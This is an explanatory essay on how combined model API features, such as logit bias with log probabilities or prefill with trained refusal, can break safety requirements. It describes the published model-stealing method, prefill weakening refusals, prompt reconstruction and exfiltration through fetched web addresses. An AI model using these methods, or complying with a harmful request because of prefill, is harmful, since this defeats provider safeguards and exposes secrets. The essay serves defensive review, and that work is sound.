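# Unanticipated interactions between model API features as a source of safety failures

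## API features and what it means for them to interact

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their language models through an application programming interface, or API. A developer's program sends a request to the provider's servers, which run the model and return a reply. Most of a request is plain text, but providers also offer API features, which are functions and settings that change how the model produces its reply or what happens to the reply afterwards. Developers can use these features to make chosen words less likely, write the opening of the reply, force the reply into a fixed data format, train the model further on their own examples, or let it call outside programs.

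The provider also wants the service to meet certain safety requirements whichever features the developer turns on, such as refusing some requests and keeping some data secret. A safeguard is a mechanism meant to uphold one of these requirements, such as trained refusal, a classifier, or encryption. An API feature can pass every test its own team runs and still break a safety requirement when a developer combines it with another feature. Engineers call this a feature interaction. They first encountered it in telephone networks, and the software researcher Zave, in *About Feature Interaction*, dates its recognition as an important problem to the early 1980s.

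### One request, from input to action

Suppose an online kitchenware shop runs a customer assistant on such an API, and a customer writes that a pot has arrived dented. The shop's program sends the complaint to the API with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the earlier messages in the conversation and descriptions of the tools the model may call. Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Anthropic's API returns that reasoning as encrypted thinking blocks, and the shop's program sends them back on the next turn so that the model has the full conversation. Anthropic now checks that each block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that were used to generate it. If any of these differ, the API returns an error, or removes the block if the developer has chosen that option.

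The list can also end with the start of the model's reply. In this technique, called prefill, the developer writes the first words and the model continues from them. It works because a language model produces text by extending the text it has so far, and the developer's opening sits in the same place as one the model wrote itself. According to Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response*, a guide for older models, developers can use prefill to skip preambles, enforce a format such as JSON, or keep a character consistent in role-play. JSON is a common text format that puts data in named fields inside curly braces, so the shop might supply an opening brace to make the reply start as data instead of a greeting. Anthropic has since withdrawn prefill from its newest models. On Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, a prefilled request returns an error, and Anthropic tells developers to put instructions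 in the system prompt instead.

All this text then passes through the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. A fine-tuning endpoint lets a customer adjust them again with its own examples before the request arrives. The hiring platform Indeed fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to write better explanations of why a job suited a job seeker. OpenAI reports that this cut the number of tokens in the prompt by 80% and let Indeed go from under one million messages a month to roughly 20 million. OpenAI is now closing the service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, even active customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027, but the models they have already tuned will run until OpenAI deprecates the underlying base model.

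A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. For each token in the vocabulary the weights yield a score, the logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Some APIs return the natural logarithm of pᵢ, called the log probability or logprob. The shop can use the logprob as a rough measure of confidence when the model sorts complaints into categories, and pass doubtful cases to a person.

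Logit bias lets a developer add a number to the score of a particular token before the model selects one. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer discourages the word "pot" in a sentence about making soup, and the reply might then include "saucepan" instead. Suppose the vocabulary has just three tokens, with scores of 2 for "pot" and 1 and 0 for the others. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so "pot" has a probability of 7.39/11.11, or 66.5%. A bias of −2 lowers its score to 0 and its exponential to 1. The total falls to 4.72, which changes all three probabilities even though the developer changed only one score.

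| Token | Original score | No bias | Bias of −2 on "pot" | Bias of −100 on "pot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pot | 2 | 66.5% | 21.2% | practically 0% |
| pan | 1 | 24.5% | 57.6% | 73.1% |
| bowl | 0 | 9.0% | 21.2% | 26.9% |

In every column "pan" stays 2.72 times as likely as "bowl". More generally, a bias of b on a token multiplies its odds by exp(b). A bias of 1 multiplies them by about 2.7, and a bias of 100 by a number with 44 digits. That fits OpenAI's guidance that values between −1 and 1 shift the likelihood, while −100 should ban the token and 100 should force it. OpenAI notes that a word can still appear after its token is banned, with different capitalisation or as a sequence of other tokens. The setting runs from −100 to 100 and is available only for some of the models in OpenAI's Chat Completions interface.

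The shop's ordering software can't do much with free prose, so the developer turns on structured outputs and supplies a schema, a description of the fields the reply must have: order number, fault, remedy wanted. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* gives a similar use, in which the model turns a sales email into four fields covering the sender's name, address, plan of interest and wish for a demonstration. Providers enforce the schema through constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the required format. Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, describe the general procedure. At each step a program called a completion engine tries every token in the vocabulary as a continuation of the text so far. It returns a mask m that holds a 1 for each token the format allows and a 0 for each of the rest. The zeros remove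 those tokens from the draw. With a bias and a mask both in force, the formula becomes

pᵢ = mᵢ exp(zᵢ + bᵢ) / Σⱼ mⱼ exp(zⱼ + bⱼ)

If the schema allowed only "pan" or "bowl" at this point in the reply, the mask would produce the same figures as the last column of the table. Both features act on the same quantity, but no bias is large enough to bring back a token whose mask is 0.

The set of permitted tokens changes as the reply grows. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes a schema with one numeric field called "value". An opening brace is valid at the start but not once the model is halfway through the field's name. OpenAI converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what may follow what, and checks it after every token. In OpenAI's tests, this hard constraint was more reliable than training alone. Training brought the August 2024 GPT-4o model to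 93% on OpenAI's own benchmark of complicated schemas, and blocking the tokens the grammar forbids raised the score to 100%.

Sampling then picks one token at random according to the probabilities and adds it to the reply, and the model repeats the calculation for the next token. Developers have long been able to adjust sampling. The best-known setting, temperature, divides the scores before the softmax. A low value makes the most likely token even more likely, which suits data extraction, while a high value spreads probability more evenly across tokens, which suits brainstorming. Anthropic now tells developers to omit temperature and related settings on Fable 5.2, where some values return an error.

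The provider may also run checks on the exchange. Claude Fable 5.1 has safety classifiers, and according to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, a request that they decline comes back marked as a refusal, with a category. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* distinguish refusals that arrive before any output from those that arrive midway through it, so a developer may already have part of a reply when the refusal comes. According to OpenAI's *Model guidance*, OpenAI's systems monitor GPT-6 Astra for misalignment asynchronously, without holding back the reply, and trigger alerts when necessary.

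Finally, the reply may be a request for action. With tool calling, the model writes the name of an outside program and its inputs, and either the developer's software or the provider's servers run the program. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* mentions an assistant that queries a database to help users with their orders. The kitchenware shop needs roughly the same thing, to look up the order for the dented pot and then book a replacement. Each result joins the message list as a new message, and the whole path begins again. Text from a web page or a database record thus enters the same list that holds the developer's instructions.

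### Two features on one telephone line

Telephone companies had trouble with this kind of layering decades earlier. *Feature interaction* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2002) defines a feature as a component of functionality additional to the core software. Different developers usually write the features, add them at different stages, and test each one alone or with one particular service.

Their simplest example involves a single subscriber with two features. Call waiting signals a second incoming call to somebody who is already on the phone, and call forwarding on busy sends that second call to another number. Each works well without the other. But when a second call arrives during a conversation, the network can either forward it, in which case the subscriber never hears the call-waiting signal, or give the signal, in which case the call doesn't go to the other number. One feature fails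 either way, even though neither has a bug.

*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) uses the same example and describes the general pattern. Engineers divide a system into parts, design and test them separately, and then see unexpected behaviour when they combine them. Separate tests miss the problem because each part relies on assumptions about its surroundings that hold during those tests. The paper's example from ordinary software is a pair of plugins for the blogging program WordPress. One replaces a weather tag and the other replaces typed smileys, but the weather tag happens to end in the characters of a smiley. Each plugin works correctly on the original text. With both installed, the smiley plugin may alter the tag before the weather plugin processes it, which mangles the blog post.

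Developers could avoid feature interactions by designing every feature together with every other, but few organisations can work that way, which is why Zave calls interaction a by-product of feature modularity. API features are modular in the same sense, yet many of them act on the same few things: the message list, the token scores and the text of the reply. For example, citations and structured outputs both affect the reply. Anthropic's citations feature inserts citation blocks between passages of text, but a strict schema leaves no room for them, so Anthropic's API rejects requests that turn on both. This conflict endangers nobody, but it is still a feature interaction, and the provider found it in time to block it.

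### Defining an interaction

Calder and colleagues also describe the idea formally, as a common thread in several earlier methods. Feature F₁ on its own satisfies property φ₁, and feature F₂ on its own satisfies property φ₂. If the system with both features fails to satisfy φ₁ and φ₂ together, there is an interaction. For a safety review it is often handier to use one base system B and one safety requirement R. Features f and g interact with respect to R when all of the following hold:

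- B with f meets R.
- B with g meets R.
- B with both f and g does not meet R.

A combination of features can be harmless under one requirement and a failure under another, which is why the words "with respect to R" matter. In 2024 OpenAI suggested that developers give the model a separate schema field for its chain of thought, or step-by-step reasoning, since this can improve the final answer. Anthropic now directs developers to keep reasoning in thinking blocks and warns that a schema field for step-by-step reasoning may lead to a refusal. Such a field is good practice unless the provider has a rule against showing the reasoning, in which case the field may leak it.

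Whether a language model meets R is rarely a plain yes or no. Kästner and colleagues stress that machine-learned components have no specification that settles whether the output is correct for every input, and that everyone expects some wrong outputs. R therefore needs a numerical threshold, such as "the model complies with at most 1% of a fixed set of harmful requests". Suppose the base system complies with 0.4% of the set, f or g alone raises this to 0.8%, and the two together raise it to 1.2%. R holds with either feature alone but fails with both, so f and g interact, even though each adds the same 0.4 percentage points as it does alone.

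A statistician would say that those figures show no interaction. In machine learning, a "feature" can also mean an input variable, such as the floor area of a house, and two such features interact when their joint effect on a prediction differs from the sum of their separate effects. For example, extra floor area might add more to the predicted price in an expensive district than in a cheap one. Kästner and colleagues caution readers not to confuse the two meanings. The engineering sense concerns whether a system still behaves as it should after someone combines its parts, and effects that simply add together can be enough to break it.

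If B with f already fails R, then f is unsafe alone. For example, a refund tool with no approval step violates a requirement for human approval in every configuration that includes it, and testing that tool alone will reveal the fault. An interaction, by definition, does not show up when each feature is tested alone. The provider also has more ways to fix an interaction, since changing f, changing g or forbidding the pair may each be enough.

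### Safeguards as features

So far f and g have been things that a developer switches on, but the telephone literature also treats protective mechanisms such as call screening as features. In another example from Calder and colleagues, subscriber A has call screening, which blocks calls from A's line to a list of numbers that includes C's. A calls B, whose line is busy and forwards its calls to C. If the forwarding goes through, A is connected to a number that the screening was meant to block. Calder and colleagues add that interactions involving more than one user can be very hard to detect, partly because the features may act at different stages of a call and in different places.

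Trained refusal and prefill interact in much the same way. Refusal training makes a model likely to refuse harmful requests, and a refusal normally begins with the opening words of the reply. To the extent that the training works through those first words, it depends on the safety assumption that the model writes its own opening. A safety assumption is something that must be true of the rest of the system for a safeguard to work. Prefill makes this one false by letting the caller write the opening. The model may then comply with a request it would otherwise have refused, even though prefill works as documented and the refusal training hasn't changed.

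The definition with a single R needs care here because, without refusal training, B with prefill refuses nothing and so fails R before the two are combined. The version with two properties works better. Let φ₁ be "the model refuses harmful requests" and φ₂ be "the reply continues from the developer's text". Refusal training provides φ₁ and prefill provides φ₂, but a system with both may not satisfy both properties together. The single-R version is still convenient when f and g are both API features and all the safeguards are in B.

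Listing refusal training as a separate feature means that its assumptions are listed too. If a reviewer included it in B instead and called prefill unsafe alone, the observed behaviour would be the same, but this would attribute the whole fault to prefill, when half of it lies in a refusal that depends on the first few words. Nothing in that classification would indicate a need to repeat the test after the provider retrains the model. The label "unsafe alone" is right for something like the refund tool, which breaks a requirement without weakening any safeguard.

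Providers already publish examples of features that interfere with safeguards, though they don't call them feature interactions. Anthropic puts a watermark into text from several Claude models so that people can identify it as AI-generated. According to Anthropic, text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 may lack the watermark if the request sets temperature or a related sampling setting to a non-default value.

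Structured outputs raise the same issue for refusals. A refusal in plain English isn't valid JSON, so a mask that always enforced the schema would give its tokens zero probability, however strongly training favoured them. To allow refusals, Anthropic gives the refusal message precedence over the schema, and OpenAI added a separate refusal field to its responses so that the developer's software can recognise a refusal that doesn't fit the format.

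### The failures at issue

Combinations like these can cause four kinds of safety failure. One is harmful compliance, in which the model carries out a request it should have refused, as when prefill weakens a refusal.

Combining API features can also leak information about the model or its reasoning. Researchers once used logit bias and log probabilities together to recover part of a commercial model's weights. Encrypted thinking blocks exist alongside features that return unencrypted text, and Anthropic has a refusal category specifically for attempts to extract reasoning.

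API features can expose personal data in places that look purely technical. To save time, Anthropic caches each compiled schema for up to 24 hours after its last use, separately from the messages, and the cached copy lacks the protections that messages containing health information receive. A clinic that uses structured outputs must therefore keep patient details out of its schemas' field names and lists of permitted values. Tools pose a more direct risk, because a web address can contain data, and fetching the address sends that data to whoever runs the site. In October 2026 Anthropic restricted the web fetch tool in its managed agent service to addresses that had already appeared in the session, for example in a user's message or a search result. The tool can't fetch an address that appears only in the model's output. Anthropic said it made the change to reduce the risk of data exfiltration,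 the unauthorised removal of data.

Unauthorised action causes harm through what a tool does, such as making a purchase, deleting a file or sending a message without the user's approval, rather than through what the model writes. The kitchenware shop may have good reason to let its assistant read customers' emails and, separately, to let it issue refunds. If the text of an email can trigger a refund, the shop has allowed something it did not approve when it granted either permission.

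## A published case: logit bias and log probabilities

In March 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues reported in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that an ordinary customer could copy part of a commercial language model through its API. They used two features that OpenAI and Google both offered at the time, logit bias and log probabilities.

Developers had good reasons to use each feature. Logit bias can discourage particular words, and several research groups had also used it to hold replies to a format or to imitate fine-tuning without training anything. Log probabilities let developers gauge the model's confidence, and OpenAI's *Using logprobs* shows how to do this when sorting news headlines into categories.

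The information at risk was about the model itself. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size and architecture, citing competition and safety. Secrecy bears on safety because a model is easier to attack when more is known about it.

### Why the pair reveals more than either setting

Just before a language model scores the vocabulary, it holds a list of internal numbers. The length of that list is the model's width, or hidden dimension. The last layer is a matrix of weights that turns the list into one score per token:

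z = Wg

Here g is the list of internal numbers, W is the last layer's matrix, with one row for each token, and z is the list of scores. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the width. Llama, a family of models whose weights Meta has released, had 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192, so for a given W, at most 8,192 numbers determined all 32,000 scores.

Suppose a tiny model has the same vocabulary of "pot", "pan" and "bowl", a width of 1, and last-layer weights of 2, 1 and 0. An internal number of 1 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0, and an internal number of 3 gives 6, 3 and 0. Anyone who sees a few complete lists of scores can work out that a single number lies behind each list and that the weights are in the ratio 2:1:0. They can't tell whether the weights are 2, 1 and 0 or 4, 2 and 0, because doubling the weights and halving the internal number gives the same scores. Linear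 algebra finds the same kind of pattern in thousands of dimensions, with the same kind of ambiguity. Carlini and colleagues prove that nobody can remove this ambiguity by looking at the outputs of a transformer, the standard design for language models.

Complete lists of scores therefore reveal a lot, but the team knew of no production API that returned them. OpenAI's API returned log probabilities for only the five most likely tokens at each position.

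A customer with access only to log probabilities learns about just the few most likely tokens, while one with access only to logit bias can change any token's score but sees only which token the model outputs. Carlini and colleagues calculate that each such output carries at most log₂ of the vocabulary size in bits. For a vocabulary of 100,000, that is about 17 bits, which is very little information about 100,000 unknown scores.

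With both settings on, the customer can lift an unlikely token into the short list by giving it a large enough bias. The log probability returned for that token depends on its original score and on the bias, which the customer chose. Each response still covers only five tokens, but over many responses the customer can learn about every token.

### Five models, with OpenAI's permission

The team first tried its method on six models with public weights, where it could check the answers. For five of them, the measured width was within one of the correct value. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the method gave 757 instead of the stated 768, and the team found that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

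The researchers then chose five commercial models that OpenAI was offering on 1 January 2024, because these were the only production models they could get permission for in advance.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
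| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. The researchers extracted the whole last layer from only two older models, ada and babbage, for $16 in total. After allowing for the unavoidable ambiguity, they found typical errors of 0.0005 and 0.0007 per weight. Random weights were off by about 0.02 in their tests on public models. They did not extract the last layers of the other three models, in order to protect the weights, and at OpenAI's request they did not publish the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models.

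The method recovers only the last layer. Earlier layers involve nonlinear operations, which destroy the simple proportions that the method relies on, and the team saw no obvious way around this. The team also knew of no immediate practical consequence of learning the last layer, but thought the result mattered because width usually correlates with the total number of parameters, the layer might help with other attacks, and nobody had previously extracted precise information about a deployed transformer's weights. The team left open whether such extraction is a bigger threat than distillation, in which a competitor uses normal API access to train its own model to imitate another's outputs. Judged by the harm done, this was a minor failure, though it revealed information that OpenAI had deliberately kept secret.

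### Disclosure and a second discovery

A blog post by the same team, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), gives the timeline. The researchers had the basic idea in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial APIs. They built a proof of concept in November. In December they notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, and several popular ones that were not, in case a variant of the method worked there. After a standard 90-day disclosure period, Google changed its API, OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, and the team published.

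The researchers also deleted all the data they had extracted, which slightly limited their later work. They devised a test that infers how a model rescales its internal numbers, but could no longer run it on the GPT-3.5 data.

Meanwhile, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta at the University of Southern California had found the same weakness. For *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), they collected nearly 6,000 complete lists of token probabilities from another version of gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024. From these they estimated that the model's width was at most about 4,600 to 4,650. Widths are usually powers of two, and faulty outputs could have inflated the measurement, so they guessed 4,096. Most known models of that width have around 7 billion parameters, but the total could be much higher if the model uses only some of its parameters for each token. This made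 public an estimate of the kind of figure that Carlini and colleagues had agreed to withhold. Carlini and colleagues cite this second discovery as a reason to publish, because others, including malicious actors, were likely to find such a simple method anyway.

Finlayson and colleagues regarded the leak as a feature. If the scores change but the pattern behind them doesn't, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the pattern changes too, it has probably retrained the whole model. Customers could use this to detect unannounced updates, and auditors could catch a company reselling an open model against its licence. Finlayson and colleagues concluded that these benefits outweighed the harm and that providers didn't need to change their APIs.

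Finlayson and colleagues mainly disagree with OpenAI about whether a model's width needs to be secret. A provider that doesn't mind customers knowing the width has much less to fix. Their argument is more persuasive for the width than for the last layer, because they defend disclosing the width partly on the ground that it doesn't give a competitor the layer's weights. Carlini and colleagues had obtained those weights for two models, up to a linear transformation.

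### The possible defences

Carlini and colleagues considered several ways to stop or hinder the extraction, all of which have drawbacks. The simplest is to remove logit bias, which all their methods need, but developers also use it to steer word choice. Replacing it with a blocklist, a list of tokens that the model may not produce, would preserve some of those uses. The kitchenware shop could still ban "pot", but it could no longer make "pan" slightly more likely.

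A narrower option is to forbid using logit bias and log probabilities in the same request. Developers could still use each feature separately, so the restriction would affect only those who need both at once.

The provider could instead add noise to the scores. The team's preliminary experiments confirmed that more noise makes the extracted weights less accurate. It also makes the log probabilities less useful to everyone who relies on them, including developers who only want to measure confidence. The rounding that providers already do to save memory does not give the same protection. When the team stored Llama-7B's weights at 8-bit and 4-bit precision instead of 16-bit, its method recovered the same width in the same number of queries.

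Rate limits would leave both features in place but cap the number of requests with logit bias for any one prompt. Developers who use logit bias heavily would reach the cap. The provider would also have to keep records of every customer's requests and pool them across accounts to catch people who open several, which creates a privacy risk. The provider couldn't base the cap on the model's width, because the cap would then reveal the width.

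Providers could also look for suspicious patterns of requests. This would leave every feature in place, but it would require monitoring customers and could flag honest developers whose traffic is unusual. Carlini and colleagues warn that people can often evade the detectors proposed for similar attacks.

Finally, the provider could change the model. One design splits the last layer in two and puts a nonlinear step between the halves. The second half would need more weights than the square of the vocabulary size, which is over 10 billion for a vocabulary of 100,000. This would presumably raise prices or slow the service for customers. Finlayson and colleagues point to existing architectures whose scores don't follow a low-dimensional pattern. These would close the leak completely, but the provider would have to train a new model.

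A less expensive trick works on a finished model, but it only disguises the model's width. The provider adds dummy dimensions to the last layer and feeds them random noise, with weights too small to affect predictions noticeably. In a test, this made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide instead of 768.

### What OpenAI and Google changed

OpenAI chose a variant of the narrower option. It stopped logit bias from affecting the log probabilities that the API returns, but the bias still influenced which token the model picked.

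Developers noticed almost at once. In *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one wrote that the behaviour had changed as of 4 March and that the API would now return up to 20 log probabilities instead of five. The person who started the thread had wanted to remove certain tokens from the list and sample from the rest. In another thread, *Logit_bias does not work now*, a developer who had been boosting chosen tokens so that only they would appear in the list was looking for a workaround. Both wanted to combine the two features for legitimate purposes, not to copy a model, and the fix ended those uses.

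Google responded similarly. According to the team's blog post, both companies limited customers' ability to supply logit bias and request log probabilities together. The restriction made extraction more expensive but did not prevent every method of doing it.

Whether this counts as a feature interaction therefore depends on how the provider words the requirement. If the requirement is that nobody can learn anything about the last layer, logit bias alone violates it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that their method is ten times cheaper with both settings than without log probabilities. If the requirement is that extraction must cost more than a stated sum, the two settings together may therefore violate it even if neither does alone.

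OpenAI had already restricted a similar pair of features in 2023, when it stopped customers from combining the "echo" setting with log probabilities while still allowing either alone. Echo returned the customer's prompt along with the model's reply, so the combination gave the model's probabilities for text the customer had written, which is useful for measuring how well the model predicts a passage. Had the combination still been available, extracting the last layer would have cost less, because one request could have returned log probabilities at many positions in a text.

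### What a reviewer could have noticed

A reviewer could have found part of this problem in the documentation. Logit bias changes the scores before the model selects a token, and the API calculated log probabilities from the changed scores. The five-token limit didn't restrict what customers could learn, because they could use logit bias to choose the five tokens.

But providers may never have meant that limit as a safeguard. Finlayson and colleagues think providers return short lists mainly because full ones are large and expensive to send, and perhaps also to prevent abuse. If providers had not documented the limit as a protection, they had no reason to check whether another feature undid it.

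The other half of the problem is that full lists of scores reveal the last layer. To see this, the reviewer would have needed some linear algebra or knowledge of earlier papers that each covered part of the idea. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues showed that customers could steal machine-learning models through prediction APIs. In 2018, Yang and colleagues described the low-dimensional pattern in language models' outputs, which they called the "softmax bottleneck". In 2021, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues extracted a private last layer from a model whose other layers were public.

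The most direct warning came in November 2023, when Morris and colleagues used logit bias to recover full lists of probabilities from restricted APIs in order to reconstruct hidden prompts. The same two features therefore threatened a second secret, the instructions that a developer gives the model and may not want users to read. A reviewer who knew only that the two features together yield full lists could have asked which secrets those lists might reveal, and Morris and colleagues had already shown that hidden prompts were one.

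A reviewer could reasonably have flagged the combination of logit bias and log probabilities and asked someone with the right expertise what full lists of log probabilities reveal. It would be unfair to expect the reviewer to predict the whole result, since Carlini and colleagues specialize in this kind of attack and took three years to get from the idea to a practical use. The 2023 restriction on echo gave OpenAI a further reason to check what else could be combined with log probabilities.

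### The settings in current APIs

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its interfaces, still lists logit bias alongside log probabilities for up to 20 tokens per position. With the newer GPT-6 models, however, developers must leave out log probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none", according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow that value, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so those two return no log probabilities.

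Google, by contrast, announced log probabilities for the Gemini API on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025, so that developers could see likely alternatives to the model's output (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). A developer has since reported that Google's newer interface lacks them (*Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*). Anthropic never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable in 2024.

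Weights & Biases, which hosts models for developers, lists both logit bias and log probabilities in its request format. If anyone can download a model's weights, its last layer is already public, so offering both features does not violate any requirement to keep that layer secret.

Later research found that log probabilities disclose some information even without logit bias. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues used a single API call to identify the number format of a model's scores. They found 32-bit numbers in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and a 16-bit format in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. *What do your logits know?* (2026) examined what the top scores reveal about a model's input, using simple classifiers trained to predict attributes that the model had not been asked about. Accuracy fell when the classifiers had only the information that a standard API exposes,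 but it stayed above chance for many attributes, even with just the top 20 scores.

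## Listing the features, their safety assumptions and their possible conflicts

A release review starts with an inventory, which is a table with a row for every feature and safeguard in the service. Each row records what the item reads, changes, reveals and stores, who controls it, and which safety assumption it relies on. For example, an inventory would have listed in one table two facts from OpenAI's public documentation about separate settings: logit bias changed the token scores, and log probabilities reported them.

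### Filling in the inventory

*Feature interaction: the security threat from within software systems* (Nhlabatsi, Laney and Nuseibeh, 2008) gives a reason for listing features with their assumptions and possible conflicts. It describes a feature by its specification, its requirement and its context, which is the parts of its surroundings that it depends on. Two features that each meet their requirement alone may fail to do so together if their contexts overlap. In one of the paper's examples, a smart home's security feature records burglars and its entertainment feature records television programmes, both on the same DVD recorder. If a burglar arrives while a programme is recording, one of the recordings fails.

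The features of a model API share the message list, the token scores, the text of the reply, and any caches or logs. The inventory records W for each feature. In the rows below, the behaviour entries come from documentation, but the safety assumptions are mostly inferred, because providers seldom state them.

| Feature or safeguard | Reads and changes | Reveals and stores | Controlled by | Safety assumption |
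|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit bias | Changes the scores of chosen tokens | Reveals which token wins | Developer | No other feature reports the biased scores |
| Log probabilities | Reads the token probabilities | Reveals those of the likeliest tokens | Developer, up to the provider's limit | Developers can't choose which tokens make the list |
| Prefill | Writes the start of the reply | Reveals how the model continues it | Developer | Refusals don't depend on the reply's first words |
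| Trained refusal | Reads the conversation and makes a refusal likelier | Reveals that the model declined | Provider | The model writes its own opening |
| Structured outputs (Anthropic) | Blocks tokens that break the schema and adds a system prompt explaining the format | Stores the compiled schema for up to 24 hours after last use | Developer | The schema contains no health data |
| Health-data protection (Anthropic) | Covers prompts and responses | Limits who can see or keep them | Provider | Health data appears only in prompts and responses |
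| Web fetch (Anthropic's managed agents) | Reads a web page and adds its text to the messages | Reveals the address to whoever runs the site | Developer turns it on, model picks the address | The address contains no private data |

A feature's name doesn't reliably show what its row should contain. Structured outputs, for example, limits what the model can write, but it also changes what the model reads, because Anthropic adds a system prompt for it. Copies of a reply can also end up outside the provider's servers. If Anthropic's Java library fails to convert a reply into the developer's data type, the error message includes the reply, and Anthropic advises developers not to log such messages unredacted if the reply may be sensitive.

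The reviewer should also record the limits of each promise. Anthropic describes structured outputs as always valid, but documents several exceptions. A refusal may not match the schema, a reply that hits the token limit may be incomplete, and a value from a fixed list may come back with different capitalisation. The kitchenware shop's program might look for "Replacement Requested" and receive "Replacement requested", with no error. That is harmless in most programs, but not in one that uses the exact wording to decide whether a person must approve an action.

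The column of safety assumptions takes the most work. Bredereke's talk on telephone software, *Feature Orientation Considered Harmful?*, defines the interface between two modules as the assumptions they make about each other. By that definition, an API reference describes only part of the interface. It gives the allowed range for logit bias, −100 to 100, but not what else must hold for the setting to be safe. Calder and colleagues likewise argued that, in the telephone industry's new APIs, specifying the form of the messages between components does not prevent interactions. Engineers also need to specify what the messages mean, which is complex and hard to do.

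An assumption may also hold by luck. Calder and colleagues cite Hoover and Rochefort's observation that initial "accidental" correctness is a major cause of interactions. The five-token limit on log probabilities may be an example, since any secrecy it provided was probably a side effect of keeping responses small.

A row can go out of date even when the feature it describes hasn't changed. Thüm (2026), in *WIFI*, recalls a baby-monitor app that worked for months after careful testing. Then Skype, which had been on the same phone for years, updated automatically and made the phone show a prompt asking whether to place calls through Skype. Presumably nobody was near the phone to respond. Thüm asks where anyone could have documented this interaction, given 3.5 million Android apps, and whom to blame for it. An API provider has an easier job because it controls its own list of features and can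 recheck the affected rows whenever a feature or the model changes.

An inventory can be simple. *A pragmatic approach to service interaction filtering between call control services* (Kolberg and Magill, 2002) describes each telephone service with three facts: who triggers it, which connection the caller was trying to make, and which connection results. The paper leaves out timing because it would have made the descriptions considerably more complex, and the contents of screening lists because a first pass did not need that much detail. Short descriptions also suit a competitive market, where companies lack detailed technical information about each other's services. A provider reviewing its own API can find out much more, but it may know as little about the tools that a developer connects.

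### Why separate tests are not enough

Kästner and colleagues explain why, when one part of a service is a trained model, testing every row of the inventory thoroughly does not guarantee that the whole service is safe.

They contrast such models with an ordinary program that computes taxes in three steps: income, deductions and the printed return. Each step has a specification, so a tester can tell whether its output is correct for the input it received. The return is correct if all three steps are, and when it is wrong, the tester can find the step at fault. Fixing that step may expose another bug, but shouldn't make the program less correct.

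Engineers use machine learning where they can't write such a specification, so they measure a model's average accuracy on a sample of inputs instead. The average doesn't show which inputs the model will get wrong, and another component may produce more of those inputs.

Kästner and colleagues take their main example from a 2017 study by Nushi and colleagues of a system that writes captions for photographs. One model lists the objects in the picture, a second writes 500 candidate sentences and ranks them, and a third picks the best. For one photograph, the system chose "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The first model had listed a blender that wasn't there, though with low confidence. The second used the blender in an odd sentence, which it ranked 108th, and the third picked that sentence anyway. All three contributed to the error, and it is hard to say which one to fix.

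In another photograph, the system described a teddy bear on top of a computer, but there was no computer in the picture. When the researchers corrected the list of objects by hand, the caption got worse and included a person wearing glasses. Kästner and colleagues suspect that the second model rated glasses as more likely on a person than on a bear. Better refusal training could in principle likewise make some combination of API features less safe, so a provider can't assume that test results for one model will hold for the next.

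More careful documentation would not entirely solve this, even for ordinary software. Kästner and colleagues return to the two WordPress plugins that mangled a blog post. If each plugin's developer had assumed an untouched post, nobody could have used the plugins together. But developers who allowed for any change another plugin might make first could not have promised anything useful about the result. Developers of API features face a similar choice about what to assume other settings may do to the message list or the token scores.

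It is unclear how far the argument applies to model APIs. The paper is an essay built around a few examples, and it does not estimate how often separately tested parts fail together. It also acknowledges that ordinary software rarely has complete specifications, but that dividing a system into parts usually works. Much of a model API is ordinary software. Adding a bias to a score, blocking a token and deleting a cache entry after 24 hours all follow exact rules that an engineer can check.

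The lack of specifications is a bigger obstacle to preventing harmful compliance than to preventing many kinds of leak. Nhlabatsi and colleagues note that engineers have to turn a security requirement into something a system can do. For a car, "prevent theft" becomes "keep the doors locked". A provider can turn "protect health data" into "keep health data out of schemas", which is at least a definite rule. It can't do the same for "refuse harmful requests", because no rule settles whether the model should refuse each possible request.

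### What a partial specification can still do

A reviewer who can't specify the right reply can still write down each feature's goal. Kästner and colleagues suggest this for a smart home, where the goals of heating, cooling and opening the windows plainly overlap. In an API, the goals of trained refusal and prefill conflict whenever the developer's prefilled text begins to comply with a harmful request, and the reviewer can see this without running the model.

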